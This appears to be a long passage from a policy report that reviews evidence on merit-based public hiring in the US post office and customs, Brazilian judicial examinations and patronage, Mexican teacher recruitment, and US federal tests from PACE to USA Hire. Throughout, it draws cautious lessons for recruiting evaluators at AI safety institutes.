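The fall in errors was also concentrated in election years, and the estimated effect in other years was close to zero. Before the reform, a new government could replace many of the people who knew how to sort a city's mail. After it, more of them stayed. The American Economic Association's *Building better bureaucracy* (2024) reports that the researchers first expected merit selection to explain the gains, but Xu now attributes them mainly to lower turnover.

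### Do the two studies disagree?

The customs study found better recruits but no improvement in results. Aneja and Xu's study of post offices found better results, though the recruits were not obviously better. They point out that their estimates are within the range of effects consistent with the customs data. The table gives the main estimates, with 95 per cent ranges calculated from the standard errors in the two papers.

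| Outcome | Places covered | Estimated change | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs revenue per dollar spent | 11 | +4% | −21% to +36% |
| Postal cost per item, 1883 group | 23 | −10% | −17% to −1% |
| Delivery errors, 1883 group | 23 | −20% | −45% to +17% |
| Delivery errors, 1893 group | 556 | −17% | −28% to −6% |

The customs study could easily have missed an improvement as large as the one in the post offices. There were only 11 covered districts, and revenue rose and fell with trade, so the range of its estimate includes a gain of a third as well as a loss of a fifth. Moreira and Pérez write that they can rule out an increase in total revenue above 21 per cent, but only when they allow for different trends in each region. Without that adjustment, the same calculation gives a limit of about 40 per cent. The post office data are also imprecise when they cover few places. The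 fall in errors among the first 23 cities is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

There may also have been a real difference between the two services. The postal rules covered all clerks and carriers in a qualifying office, so a postmaster could not escape them by creating lower-paid clerkships. The exempt posts in the customs houses probably held back improvement there. The political appointment of collectors explains the difference less well, because postmasters in large cities also remained political appointees, and their offices improved.

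### Choosing people and keeping them

An examination can improve an office by finding more capable people and by stopping politicians from replacing experienced staff after an election. In 1883 employees had no tenure, and a new chief could dismiss them freely. But the chief had much less reason to create a vacancy once he could no longer give it to a friend. The Civil Service Commission predicted this at the time.

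The post office records support that account. Employees hired through patronage before the reform became more likely to stay, although they had not been selected by examination. Five years after an office came under the rules, about half its staff had been hired before the change, so the improvement began while many of the old appointees still worked there.

The way the 1893 extension was made makes it even less likely that better selection explains the early gains. According to Johnson and Libecap's figures, Harrison placed most of these posts under the rules in his last months in office, after losing the election. Since 1888, employees had not needed to take a test when their posts came under the system. Harrison's order therefore kept thousands of patronage appointees in jobs that the incoming party could otherwise easily have handed out. Presidents had a partisan motive for such orders,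 though Johnson and Libecap calculate that last-minute additions made up only about a fifth of the system's growth up to 1913.

Formal protection from dismissal may explain part of the later improvement in these cities, because McKinley's rule on dismissals took effect four years after they joined the system. It cannot explain the lower turnover in the customs houses up to 1893, where rules on hiring were enough to discourage political firing. American officials whom agencies have moved into Schedule Policy/Career are in a partly similar position, because they are recruited on a nonpartisan basis but have weak protection from removal. Their job security may depend in practice on how much say politicians have over their replacements.

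Longer service also seems to have weakened the parties locally. Aneja and Xu found that the number of party-affiliated newspapers fell by about 9 per cent in covered cities. They treat this as a sign that local parties had lost members and money along with the jobs, but the evidence is indirect.

### From mail clerks to evaluators

Evidence about postal clerks is a weak guide to staffing AI safety research. Clerks did much the same work each year, and a supervisor could count their mistakes. A clerk who had learned where a city's mail should go was still useful after the next election. People who evaluate AI models also gain judgement with experience, but the models and the methods for testing them change within months, so long service alone may add less. Aneja and Xu limit their conclusion to rank-and-file staff, and expect the benefits of insulating staff from politics to vary with seniority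 and with how much an agency's mission changes when another party takes power.

Nineteenth-century clerks often lost well-paid jobs because politicians dismissed them, whereas AI safety evaluators can leave for much higher salaries in industry. A rule against political replacement would help an AI safety institute if a new government wanted to clear out its technical staff, but it would solve only part of the problem of keeping them because it would not stop them from leaving for better pay.

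The customs officers who valued imports had more in common with evaluators. They examined the goods of businesses that gained from a low valuation, and they needed specialist knowledge to spot a false invoice. Some patronage appointees could not read the language the invoices were written in. Importers would complain if they were overcharged but had every reason to keep quiet if they were undercharged, much as a developer would if an evaluator missed a danger. The customs study cannot show whether these specialists became better at catching false invoices, because it measures the finances of whole districts, which also employed weighers, clerks and night inspectors.

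## Judges in Brazil and teachers in Mexico

Brazilian states choose judges by ranked examination, and from 2009 to 2015 a national council published how many cases each judge decided every month. These records allow a closer look at individual specialists than the American customs records did. *Selecting Top Bureaucrats* (Dahis, Schiavon and Scot, 2025) linked the court records to examination grades and found that judges with higher grades decided more cases. In Mexico, scores on an examination for teachers had almost no visible connection with how well people taught, but pupils still learned more from teachers hired by examination than from those the teachers' union picked.

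### How Brazil examines its judges

Brazil's constitution requires all judges to enter by public examination, and since 2004 candidates have also needed three years of professional legal experience. According to the study's earlier version, Dahis, Schiavon and Scot (2021), a state court that needs judges announces the number of vacancies, the syllabus and the timetable, and often more than 100 people compete for each place. The pay is among the best in public service. Judges get tenure after two years and almost never lose it, so a poorly chosen judge is likely to stay.

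Candidates begin with a multiple-choice test on the main branches of law. Those who pass take a written examination, which adds subjects such as ethics and the philosophy of law. They then draft judicial decisions in hypothetical cases, usually one civil and one criminal. Candidates find out the topic of their oral examination 24 hours ahead, then answer questions from a panel of judges and attorneys. Courts also give points for credentials such as an advanced degree, publications or an earlier post as a judge.

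Candidates who score below the minimum in any of the four examinations are eliminated. The court ranks the rest by weighted total and offers them posts in that order. Because there is a pass mark as well as a fixed number of posts, a court can leave a post empty if too few candidates pass. The officials who filled India's posts in the 1850s had no such minimum.

Markers do not know whose work they are reading until the oral examination, when the panel meets the candidates. Courts publish the grades and the examiners' names, and a candidate can object to an examiner who is related to a rival. Candidates also sue, and in 2014 a group in the state of Pará got an oral examination annulled because the panel had asked three questions instead of the promised four. In Minas Gerais, the organisers let more people into the second stage than they had announced, and two daughters of an appeal judge benefited.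 The Supreme Court ruled for the candidates who complained. They could prove their case because the organisers had published the number in advance.

### Separating judges from their courts

A simple count of decisions would be unfair, because courts differ. Judges in criminal courts decided about 20 cases a month on average, and those in small-claims courts nearly 50. Dahis and colleagues could allow for this because the average judge in their data worked in four courts. Their model is, in outline:

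*output = judge effect + court effect + adjustments for month and workload + error*

Output is measured roughly as the logarithm of the number of cases decided, so the effects of judge and court work roughly as percentages. Suppose Judge A decides 30 cases a month in one court and 45 after moving to another, while Judge B decides 40 in the first court. A's move suggests that judges decide 50% more cases in the second court, and the comparison within the first court suggests that B decides a third more cases than A. The model would therefore predict 60 cases a month for B in the second court.

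Courts assign cases to their judges at random, so no judge should get easier cases than a colleague. The results could still be misleading if judges tended to move when their productivity was already rising or falling. Dahis and colleagues examined 1,172 moves between districts and found that productivity dipped for a few months around each move but showed no longer-term trend beforehand. They estimate that differences between judges explain at least 23 per cent of the variation in output.

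They found examination results for 2,881 of these judges and compared only people who had sat the same examination. Judges who ranked in the top fifth of successful candidates decided about 21 per cent more cases than those in the bottom fifth. Among judges working in the same court in the same month, the gap was about a third, though this estimate is less precise. Much of the gap is between the lowest-ranked judges and everyone else, since even those in the second-lowest fifth decided about 14 per cent more cases than those in the lowest.

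The gap is modest for this job, where some judges decide several times as many cases as others. Among judges who entered together, the correlation between final grade and output is only about 0.07, so the grade barely predicts output. But these judges had all beaten a large field, so their grades probably varied much less than those of all the candidates. Similarly, height is a poor predictor of which professional basketball player will score most, though it matters a great deal in the whole population. The correlation among all candidates would probably be higher, but nobody can measure it, because rejected candidates never sat as judges.

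### The drafting exercise

Dahis and colleagues had a separate grade for each part of the examination for 619 judges from 20 examinations. The table shows the weight that national rules have given each part since 2009 and the part's link with output. The link is the difference in output, in standard deviations, associated with a grade one standard deviation higher, holding the other grades constant. An asterisk marks a result statistically distinguishable from zero.

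| Part of the examination | Weight | Link with output |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 10% | −0.02 |
| Written papers | 30% | +0.01 |
| Drafting a civil decision | 15% | +0.11* |
| Drafting a criminal decision | 15% | +0.04 |
| Oral examination | 20% | +0.01 |
| Credentials | 10% | −0.01 |

Drafting a decision, which is a work-sample test, predicted judges' output best. Only the civil draft was a clear predictor, but the plausible ranges for the two drafts overlap so much that the criminal draft may have been nearly as useful. The parts that tested knowledge, performance before a panel and past achievements make up 70 per cent of the final grade but added no detectable predictive power. Some of them may still have helped by screening candidates earlier. The multiple-choice test removed weak candidates before the drafting stage, so the data don't include them.

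It is also unclear why good drafters decided more cases. They may have had the particular skill the job needs, greater general ability, or a stronger wish to be judges. Dahis and colleagues conclude that a court wanting faster decisions should give the civil draft more weight.

Faster decisions are not necessarily better ones. Brazil had no systematic record for these years of how often higher courts overturned a judge, so Dahis and colleagues counted hearings as a partial check. Judges who decided more cases also held more hearings, which makes it unlikely that they were simply skipping steps, but a judge can hold many hearings and still write poor judgments. The problem would be worse at an AI safety institute that counted completed tests, because an evaluator who gave up early on a difficult model would finish sooner.

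The study also includes no judges picked by a governor or a minister. It shows that the ranking contained some information about later work, but not whether appointment would have produced better or worse judges.

### Mayors and their supporters

Political appointment is common elsewhere in Brazilian government, although examinations fill about 70 per cent of public jobs. Politicians may choose certain managers and assistants, and temporary workers are also exempt from examinations. In *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations* (2020), Colonnelli, Prem and Teso followed the careers of about two million people who had run for local councils or donated to campaigns. They focused on mayoral elections in which five percentage points or less separated the top two candidates. Chance largely decides such elections, so the two candidates' supporters should be alike except in whether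 their candidate won.

In the four years after the election, 22.5 per cent of the losers' supporters held a public job in an average year. The share was 10.5 percentage points, or 47 per cent, higher among the winners' supporters. About two-thirds of the extra jobs did not require an examination, but the winners' supporters were also 21 per cent more likely to hold jobs that did require one.

Colonnelli and colleagues suspect that fraud explains part of this. Brazilian journalists have exposed local examinations in which organisers leaked the answers, swapped papers after the test or altered the list of winners. Supporters may also apply more eagerly when their party is in office, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. Winning an election brought a party's supporters no increase in state or federal jobs, over which a mayor has little influence. An examination run by the town hall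 may therefore offer much less protection than one run by people the mayor does not control.

Mayors could have had good reasons for hiring supporters, such as shared goals or private knowledge of their abilities. Toral found that political connections made some Brazilian school directors more effective. Colonnelli and colleagues tested both reasons. If shared goals mattered most, a party's supporters in neighbouring towns should have benefited too, but they gained almost nothing. Jobs instead went most often to large donors and to candidates who had brought in many votes. Supporters also tended to lose their jobs when their party lost the next election. Colonnelli and colleagues treat this as evidence that mayors were not hiring on private knowledge of ability, but it is weaker evidence, because a new mayor might also dismiss an able opponent.

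They judged competence by whether supporters had the schooling their job normally required, and by their earlier earnings in private firms, with and without adjusting for personal background. By all these measures, the least competent supporters gained most from having their party in power. The study compared supporters only with one another, not with the strangers whom the mayor passed over, and did not measure how well they did their jobs. Other researchers, who studied ordinary party members in Brazil, found no significant evidence that the less able benefited more. Patronage may harm selection most when a politician owes a particular person a favour.

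### What happened when hiring became impartial

Examinations can also be unfair when nobody is repaying a favour. Brazil's 1988 constitution required government employers to hire impartially. Federal employers complied at once and the states much later, so Mocanu (2023), in *Designing Gender Equity*, could compare federal and state hiring for the same occupations. She extracted individual candidates' scores from millions of pages of official gazettes.

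Federal employers' main change was to hide candidates' names on written papers. Women's final scores rose by 0.07 of a standard deviation and men's fell by about as much. The gap between men's and women's chances of being hired shrank by about 44 per cent. More women also applied, which suggests that the old methods had discouraged some of them.

Employers complied in different ways depending on the occupation, which let Mocanu compare reforms. The table shows by how many percentage points each reform narrowed the gap in hiring rates.

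| Method before 1988 | Change | Fall in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Written test only | Hide names | 0.5 (from 1.5) |
| Interview or oral test only | Replace it with a blind written test | 7 (from almost 17) |
| Interview or oral test only | Keep it and add a blind written test | 5.9 (from almost 17) |
| Written test and interview | Hide names on the written test | None on average |
| Written test and interview | Hide names and drop the interview | None |

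Adding a blind test helped most where employers had been relying entirely on personal impressions. Where they already had a written test, dropping the interview did not benefit women. Mocanu argues that interviews, though open to bias, also gave employers real information about candidates, and that losing it cancelled the gain from greater fairness. She inferred this from a model of hiring because she did not observe how accurate the interviews were. She also did not measure how well anyone worked after being hired.

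In more recent data, women did as well as men on blind papers but scored about 4 percentage points lower in interviews and oral tests. The difference shrank when more women sat on the panel, mainly because the men on it gave women better marks. An oral test of this kind counts for 20 per cent of the judges' examination. In Dahis and colleagues' data, scores on it had no detectable link with judges' output.

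### Teachers chosen by the union

Mexico's teachers' union has more than a million members and long had a large say in teacher hiring. Federal law let public sector unions choose who filled half of all new posts and half of the vacancies that no current employee could fill. *Rules versus Discretion in Public Service* (Estrada 2019) compared teachers chosen by the union with teachers who had entered by examination. Estrada's 2015 working paper reports that retiring teachers commonly passed their posts to their children. In one national survey, a third of teachers said that people often sold posts. According to a leaked union document from Oaxaca, a post cost up to 300,000 pesos, about $19,000.

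In 2008 Mexico's federal government began to fill some teaching vacancies through a standardised test of reasoning, subject knowledge, teaching methods and ethics. Each state ranked its candidates, mostly by score. The teachers' union kept control of many other posts, so both methods were used until a reform took effect in 2014.

Estrada studied small, mostly rural secondary schools in which each class has one teacher and part of the teaching comes from television programmes. The sample covers 1,427 schools that received new teachers in 2010, fewer than 100 of which received people hired by test. Committees of officials and union representatives tended to send the union's choices to richer places nearer the state capital. The test-hired teachers therefore went to schools where pupils were already doing worse, and a direct comparison of results would have been unfair to them. Estrada compared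 changes instead:

*school's score = β × (share of its teachers hired by test in 2010) + school effect + state trends + school characteristics + error*

β is the estimated gain from moving from no test-hired teachers to a staff made up entirely of them. It came to 0.52 of a standard deviation in mathematics and 0.31 in Spanish. In a school with four teachers, replacing one of the union's recruits with a test-hired teacher would raise the school's average mathematics score by about 0.13. The two groups of schools had followed similar paths over the previous five years, which supports the comparison. Suspected copying in pupils' exams also fell under the test-hired teachers, so cheating is unlikely to explain their better results.

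These are very large effects. In New York, the gap between teachers in the top and bottom quarters is about 0.33 in mathematics. Estrada had only one year of results after the teachers arrived and few schools with test-hired staff, so the exact size of the effects is uncertain, but their direction was the same in several other versions of the analysis.

### A weak test that still helped

Estrada found no evidence for the obvious explanation, that the test selected better teachers. Among schools with test-hired staff, pupils learned about as much under teachers with high scores as under those with low ones. The sample was small and included only candidates who had scored well enough to be hired, so Estrada could have missed a weak relationship. But the relationship would have to be far stronger than usual to explain the result. Good studies elsewhere find that a teacher whose test score is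 one standard deviation higher raises pupils' mathematics scores by about 0.04 at most. Even recruits who scored two standard deviations above the average applicant would then account for only 0.08 of the 0.52.

The gap may have arisen because better candidates chose to take the test while weaker ones relied on the union. To check this, Estrada looked only at union recruits who had also applied through the test at some point, and found that the gap was just as large. Estrada concludes that the union had picked from near the bottom of the available candidates.

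Some of the gap may also come from motivation rather than ability. Promotion to a better school depended partly on the union, so teachers it had recruited may have felt less need to work hard in the classroom. Estrada had no measure of effort. The gap was no smaller in schools that had joined a voluntary improvement programme, but joining is only an indirect check on effort, since it might indicate a more active head.

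### The nationwide reform

From 2014 Mexico required examinations for hiring public school teachers. Bedoya, de Hoyos and Estrada (2023), in *Rule–based civil service*, studied the effect on new recruits' cognitive skills, using the teachers' own scores in a national test at the end of secondary school. According to the World Bank's *From discretion to distinction*, a summary by the same researchers, the average new teacher's score rose by 2.7 to 3.8 percentile points. Most of the improvement came from hiring fewer very weak recruits.

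One cause was that discretionary hiring fell from 37 per cent of new teachers in 2012 to 13 per cent in 2016. Many of the teachers hired this way had low scores, and later discretionary recruits were weaker than earlier ones.

The examination also became better at selecting for cognitive skill after the government put an independent agency in charge of supervising it. Each extra percentile point on the school-leaving test raised an applicant's chance of being hired through the examination by 0.13 percentage points before the reform and by 0.43 after it. The rise in average scores therefore reflects two effects of the reform, less favouritism and a better examination.

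Bedoya and colleagues compared recruits before and after the reform but did not measure how much their pupils learned. School-leaving scores are only a rough guide to how well someone will teach, although other research links teachers' cognitive skills to their effectiveness. The reform met political resistance, and the government cancelled it in 2018.

### Blocking favouritism and detecting ability

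A test can improve hiring by identifying able people or by taking the decision away from someone who would deliberately choose badly. A simple model in Estrada's working paper separates these two effects.

Suppose a teaching post pays a wage *w*, and each person's quality as a teacher equals what they could earn elsewhere. Only people who could earn *w* or less elsewhere will apply, and their quality is spread evenly between 0 and *w*. An honest expert picks the best applicant, whose quality is *w*. An honest person who cannot judge quality picks an applicant of quality *w*/2 on average. Someone who sells the post picks an applicant of quality 0, because the person with the worst alternatives gains most from the job and will pay the biggest bribe. A retiring teacher who wants to help the family has a similar reason to give the post to the child with the poorest prospects.

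A test that contains no information about quality works like a lottery, so it also gives an average quality of *w*/2. It therefore raises average quality by *w*/2 where officials sell posts, leaves it unchanged where they are honest but cannot judge applicants, and lowers it by *w*/2 where they are honest and expert.

Real governments have a mix of officials. If a share *p* of them sell posts and the rest are honest experts, discretionary appointments have an average quality of (1 − *p*) × *w*. The lottery does better only if *p* exceeds 0.5. A test that reliably found people of quality 0.7*w* would do better than discretion once *p* exceeded 0.3. A test that reveals more about ability is therefore justified at lower levels of corruption.

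Estrada's results suggest that Mexico was near the corrupt end of this range, which is why even a poor test was worth having. It would be a mistake to expect the same gain from a similar test in a laboratory whose director knows the field and wants the best people, because the test would have to identify good researchers at least as well as the director does. The Brazilian drafting exercise is better evidence than the Mexican examination that a test could do this, though its advantage was small and concerned the speed of work.

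Nobody has shown that AI safety institutes sell posts or reserve them for relatives. The likelier risks are that a director prefers former colleagues for comfort, or favours people who are friendly to a company whose models they would test. Estrada notes that hirers have less reason to care about quality when their superiors cannot recognise a bad hire or punish them for it. This applies to the officials who oversee an institute, because weak evaluators are hard to spot. Those officials may also have trouble telling whether the director is an honest expert, and therefore whether an exam would replace good judgement or bad.

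## American federal hiring tests since 1974

In 1982, the United States abandoned its main federal hiring examination for graduates after Black and Hispanic applicants sued over it. Scores on the test predicted some measures of job performance, but hardly any Black applicants scored high enough for an agency to consider them. For most of the next four decades, agencies relied on application papers, university grades and applicants' ratings of their own skills.

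### The PACE examination

The Professional and Administrative Career Examination (PACE) began in autumn 1974 as a common test for entry-level jobs in 118 occupations, including customs inspection and tax collection. It covered reading, arithmetic and several kinds of reasoning, according to *Employment Examinations* (1979), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. PACE tried to measure general ability directly, whereas Macaulay had hoped to find able people by testing them on whatever they had studied.

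The pass mark was 70 out of 100, but a candidate realistically needed 90 because agencies worked down from the top of the list. In the 1978 fiscal year, 135,403 people took the test, 76,907 passed and agencies hired 7,587 of them. Military veterans who passed got 5 or 10 extra points, so a rating could reach 110.

PACE supplied only about 5 per cent of the people hired into competitive posts that year, Noah Peters calculates in *Restoring Merit With the Right Civil Service Exam*. Peters is an adviser at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs federal hiring policy. Examiners assessed many of the others from their application papers alone. Even in the occupations that PACE covered, about half the staff had got their jobs another way, such as by promotion.

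### Evidence that PACE worked

The government spent more than $2 million developing PACE and studying its validity. Researchers asked 1,241 experts, mostly supervisors, which abilities mattered in 27 of the occupations. They then gave the test to 726 serving officials in three occupations and measured their job performance.

The researchers measured job performance with a work sample, a job knowledge test and supervisors' ratings. For the work sample, claims examiners decided a standard benefit claim, revenue officers dealt with five overdue tax accounts, and customs inspectors watched filmed inspections and identified the mistakes. PACE scores predicted every measure for claims examiners and revenue officers. They also predicted customs inspectors' results on the work sample and the knowledge test, but not their supervisors' ratings. The researchers attributed this to supervisors having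 few chances to watch inspectors at work.

They also compared officials who had entered through PACE or its predecessor with colleagues who had entered in other ways. The table shows each group's average percentile.

| Occupation | Work sample: test entrants | Work sample: others | Supervisor's rating: test entrants | Supervisor's rating: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue officers | 58 | 42 | 54 | 46 |
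| Customs inspectors | 57 | 37 | 52 | 46 |
| Claims examiners | 57 | 41 | 55 | 42 |

All the gaps were statistically significant except the one in customs inspectors' ratings. The gaps were larger on the work samples than in the supervisors' ratings, perhaps because people who do well on one test tend to do well on another. Robertson's study of British India has the same weakness.

GAO accepted the general approach but found gaps in the evidence. The researchers had tested existing staff instead of following new applicants into the job. They had studied three occupations when 12 to 15 might have been feasible, and had not checked whether scores were equally accurate for Black and white staff. OPM estimated that PACE raised federal productivity by about $500 million a year, but its calculations ranged from $53 million to $1.2 billion.

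### Unequal scores

The government had long prohibited the collection of data on applicants' race, so GAO matched test records with Social Security files. It drew samples from about 183,000 people who took PACE in 1976. These are the results after the addition of veterans' points and credit for high university grades:

| Applicants | Scored 70 or more | Scored 90 or more |
|---|---|---|
| White | 58% | 16% |
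| Black | 12% | 0.2% |
| Other races | 56% | 14% |

White applicants were about five times as likely as Black applicants to pass PACE, and about 80 times as likely to score 90 or higher. The second ratio is imprecise because so few Black applicants scored that high, but a high cut-off usually magnifies a difference between groups because only the top scorers in each group reach it. Competition for a limited number of jobs raised the score needed to be hired, and so made PACE more unequal than the difference in pass rates suggests.

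Assessments based on application papers had the opposite strengths. Among people who passed the assessments for accountants and social workers, Black applicants were as likely as white applicants to score high enough for a realistic chance of a job. However, GAO found little scientific evidence that these assessments predicted performance.

### The Luevano settlement

In January 1979 Angel Luevano and others sued OPM over PACE on behalf of Black and Hispanic applicants. Under employment law at the time, an employer whose selection method rejected one group much more often than another had to show that the method was related to the job. As a rule of thumb, regulators checked whether any group was selected at less than 80 per cent of the rate of the most successful group. They usually applied this rule to all hiring for an occupation rather than to one test, so GAO left it to the courts to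 decide whether PACE broke it.

The courts never ruled on whether PACE was discriminatory. The government denied that it was and defended the test, but in January 1981, eleven days before President Carter left office, the two sides agreed to a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. Judge Joyce Hens Green approved it that November in *Luevano v. Campbell*. The government promised to phase out PACE within three years and develop separate examinations for particular occupations. Where hiring still favoured white applicants, agencies had to make "all practicable efforts" to remove the difference.

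The decree also created two other routes into these jobs. Under the Outstanding Scholar programme, agencies could hire graduates without any test if the graduates had a grade average of at least 3.5 out of 4 or finished in the top tenth of their class. The second route helped applicants who spoke Spanish or knew Hispanic culture, where the job called for it.

OPM abolished PACE in August 1982. More than two years later, GAO (1984) reported that OPM had developed no alternative examinations for the posts PACE had covered. According to the Justice Department's *Motion to Terminate the Consent Decree* (2025), OPM produced six possible replacements in the decade after the settlement, and the most valid ones also had the most unequal results.

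In 1990 OPM introduced Administrative Careers with America, which had a written test and a self-rating questionnaire of more than 150 items. Agencies had largely dropped the written test by the mid-1990s. Officials disagree about why. The Justice Department emphasises unequal results, while Peters adds staff cuts, agencies' dislike of centralised testing and their fear of another lawsuit. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, writes in *Sunsetting Luevano One Test at a Time* (2026) that managers got weak candidates from the test. If so, the decree was not the only reason the test failed. All three accounts come from an administration that wanted to end the decree.

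The Outstanding Scholar programme became the largest route into the former PACE jobs, with between a third and nearly half of the recruits each year from 1993 to 1997. Peters puts the predictive validity of its grade requirement, meaning its correlation with later performance, at about 0.20, where 0 would mean no information and 1 a perfect forecast. About three-quarters of the programme's 1997 recruits were white, which Peters takes as evidence that it failed in its purpose. Luevano instead told a local journalist in 2025 that white people's heavy use of the programme showed the decree had not benefited only minorities and women (Payton, 2025, *Luévano Consent Decree determined in 1981 written civil service test unfair*).

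### How the decree ended

In March 2025 the Justice Department asked the court to terminate the decree. It argued that the decree discriminated by race, because it protected only two groups, and that four decades of failed replacements had shown it was unworkable. The plaintiffs negotiated, and in July both sides filed a *Joint Motion for Relief Pursuant to Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 60(b)(5)* (2025), stating that the decree had "expired by its own terms". On 1 August the judge accepted this and dismissed the case. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2025) denied the government's own motion as moot, so the court did not rule that the decree was unconstitutional.

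Green recorded that the decree's testing requirements for each group of jobs would end five years after a replacement examination came into use. Peters's claim that they had "no sunset clause and no endpoint" is therefore misleading. The decree lasted so long partly because OPM struggled to produce replacements that satisfied it.

In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that employers should not be liable for unequal test results without some sign of intentional discrimination. Its opinions guide federal agencies but do not bind the courts. An agency that introduced a new test for AI evaluators would therefore have the administration's support, but could still need evidence that the test measured something the job required.

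### Why self-ratings failed

From 2010 the usual federal assessment was a questionnaire. A typical question asks applicants how well they can process and analyse large data sets, with answers ranging from never having worked with such data to having done so independently (FedSmith, 2019).

Applicants soon learned which answer to choose. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which studies federal employment, found that agencies were worried about applicants "rating themselves as experts in every category" to reach the next stage, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. Suppose 200 people apply and 80 choose the top answer every time. The questionnaire cannot distinguish between those 80, and it ranks all of them above an honest specialist who admits to one weakness. Staff without technical training then have to tell the 80 apart by their résumés.

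In 2019 OPM and the US Digital Service, a White House technology unit, tried having specialists in the job assess applicants at the health department and the National Park Service. The specialists worked with personnel staff to decide which skills a recruit needed from the start. They read the résumés and then held structured telephone interviews, asking each remaining applicant the same questions. Only people who passed every stage counted as qualified. The agencies applied veterans' preference after this screening, so it could help only applicants whom specialists had already judged able to do the job.

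An AI safety institute could copy this method quickly, because it needs no large examination. But the screening would take time from the institute's evaluators, who are already too few. It would also rely on their judgement, so it would do less than a blind written test to stop them favouring former colleagues.

### The Chance to Compete Act

Congress restricted self-ratings in the Chance to Compete Act of December 2024. The Act calls for "technical assessments", which it defines as tools that let applicants demonstrate the skills a particular position needs. These can include work samples, reasoning tests, structured interviews and structured résumé reviews, but they cannot rely mainly on self-ratings. OPM's *Chance to Compete Act of 2024* (2026), its implementation plan, states that since 30 September 2025 agencies have been allowed to use self-ratings only to check minimum qualifications,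 with exceptions for seasonal and very junior jobs.

Practice has changed more slowly. In the first three months of 2026, only 34.3 per cent of announcements for jobs open to the public used a technical or ready-made assessment. OPM wants three-quarters of competitive positions to use skills-based assessments in fiscal year 2026 and all of them by 2028. Agencies told OPM they were held back mainly by a lack of money and expertise rather than by legal obstacles.

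OPM sells agencies a set of online tests called USA Hire. In March 2026 it extended the standard tests from 138 occupations to 412, covering every occupation on the government's main pay scale, though not yet every grade. The standard tests measure general abilities such as reasoning, reading and dealing with people. Applicants can reuse their results for jobs at different agencies, according to OPM's *Trust, but Verify*.

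Peters calls USA Hire "a comprehensive civil service exam that actually works". Like PACE, it measures general ability across many occupations, and it brings back much of PACE's content. But a general examination of the PACE kind has not returned, because USA Hire is not a single examination that leads to one national list. Each agency chooses whether to pay for it, can use a structured interview instead, and ranks the applicants for its own vacancy.

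Peters reports that the number of USA Hire assessments rose from about 26,000 in June 2025 to 262,000 in June 2026. Testing has spread quickly, but OPM is still developing a way to measure whether agencies now hire better people.

General tests would be a poor way to choose between applicants for AI evaluation jobs, because most of them reason and read well. OPM acknowledges that its tests do not fully cover highly technical jobs, and it lets agencies write or buy their own for fields such as AI and cybersecurity. Its Tech Force recruitment programme uses a commercial test of coding and data science.

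### From a score to a job offer

A federal manager does not have to hire the top scorer. The ranking rules decide which names the manager sees, and veterans' preference decides which of them the manager may choose. Suppose six people compete for one job:

| Candidate | Test score | Preference | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 96 | None | 96 |
| Ben | 90 | Veteran, +5 | 95 |
| Chloe | 94 | None | 94 |
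| Dan | 93 | None | 93 |
| Eva | 82 | Disabled veteran, +10 | 92 |
| Farid | 91 | None | 91 |

Under the rule of three, which agencies used for PACE, the manager sees Ana, Ben and Chloe. A manager cannot pass over a veteran for a non-veteran with the same or a lower ranking without an approved reason, so the choice is between Ana and Ben. Nextgov's *OPM implements years-in-the-making update to federal hiring process* (2025) reports that managers often rejected all three names and advertised the job again.

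OPM introduced category rating in 2004, and in a 2010 memorandum the president told agencies to use it instead of the rule of three. Category rating sorts candidates into broad groups and adds no points for veterans, but lists them first within their group. If the top group contains everyone who scored 90 or more on the test, it holds Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dan and Farid. The manager must normally hire Ben because he is the only veteran, although he had the lowest test score of the five.

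The "rule of many" brings back numerical ranking with a longer list of candidates. Congress authorised it in 2018, and OPM's *Reinvigorating Merit-Based Hiring Through Candidate Ranking in the Competitive and Excepted Service* (2025) put it into effect that November. An agency can refer everyone above a cut-off score, a set number of people or a top percentage. It must choose the method before advertising the job, which makes it harder to end the list just below a favoured candidate. If the agency refers the top five, the manager can hire Ana, Ben or Eva, but not Chloe or Dan, who rank below Ben.

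These results apply to scientific and professional jobs at grade GS-9, a lower-middle grade, and above. In most other jobs, a veteran with a disability rating of at least 10 per cent goes to the top of the list, whatever their score. Eva would come first there, and nobody could hire Ana without approval to pass over Eva.

| Rule | Possible choices: scientific or professional job | Possible choices: most other jobs |
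|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | Ana, Ben | Ben, Eva |
| Category rating | Ben | Ben, Eva |
| Rule of many, top five | Ana, Ben, Eva | Ben, Eva |

The longer list thus gives managers less freedom than its name suggests when veterans have applied. If no veterans had applied, the manager could choose any of the five candidates. An agency filling several identical jobs has more freedom from the fourth selection onward, when it can drop candidates, including veterans, whom it has already considered three times, according to OPM's *Merit Hiring Rule of Many and Three Considerations* (2025).

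Veterans' preference, which Congress has written into law, rewards military service. Its effect on the quality of hires depends on the test. An extra five points makes almost no difference to quality if small differences in score mean little, but it could lead the agency to hire a weaker evaluator if the test separates good evaluators from mediocre ones.

### Homeland Security's cybersecurity system

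In 2014 Congress authorised the Department of Homeland Security to create a separate personnel system for its cybersecurity staff, exempt from most of these rules. The department opened the system to applicants in November 2021. It assesses candidates with tests designed for cybersecurity work, including simulations and structured interviews, and sets pay by skill and by what other employers offer rather than by the standard federal grades. When the system opened, the normal pay ceiling was the vice president's salary, then $255,800.

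This system is the closest federal precedent for hiring AI evaluators, because it combines purpose-built tests with higher pay for a scarce technical skill. It took almost seven years to open, which is longer than any AI safety institute has existed. An institute that spent as long on its own system would need to keep rewriting the tests as AI models changed.

### Political questions in career hiring

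The Trump administration's Merit Hiring Plan of May 2025, which required the move to technical assessments, also added four short essay questions to applications for most career jobs. The administration said the essays would help find capable and committed public servants. One asked applicants how they would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities, and critics called it a loyalty test. OPM later told agencies not to reject people who left the answers blank, but managers could still read what others had written. In November 2025, federal employees' unions sued, arguing that the question about the president's priorities violated applicants' freedom of speech.

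An evaluator's political enthusiasm does not show whether they can design a sound test. Someone applying to lead an office might reasonably be asked about the government's priorities, but applicants for junior technical jobs were asked too. Even if managers ignore the answers, the question may deter some good candidates from applying.

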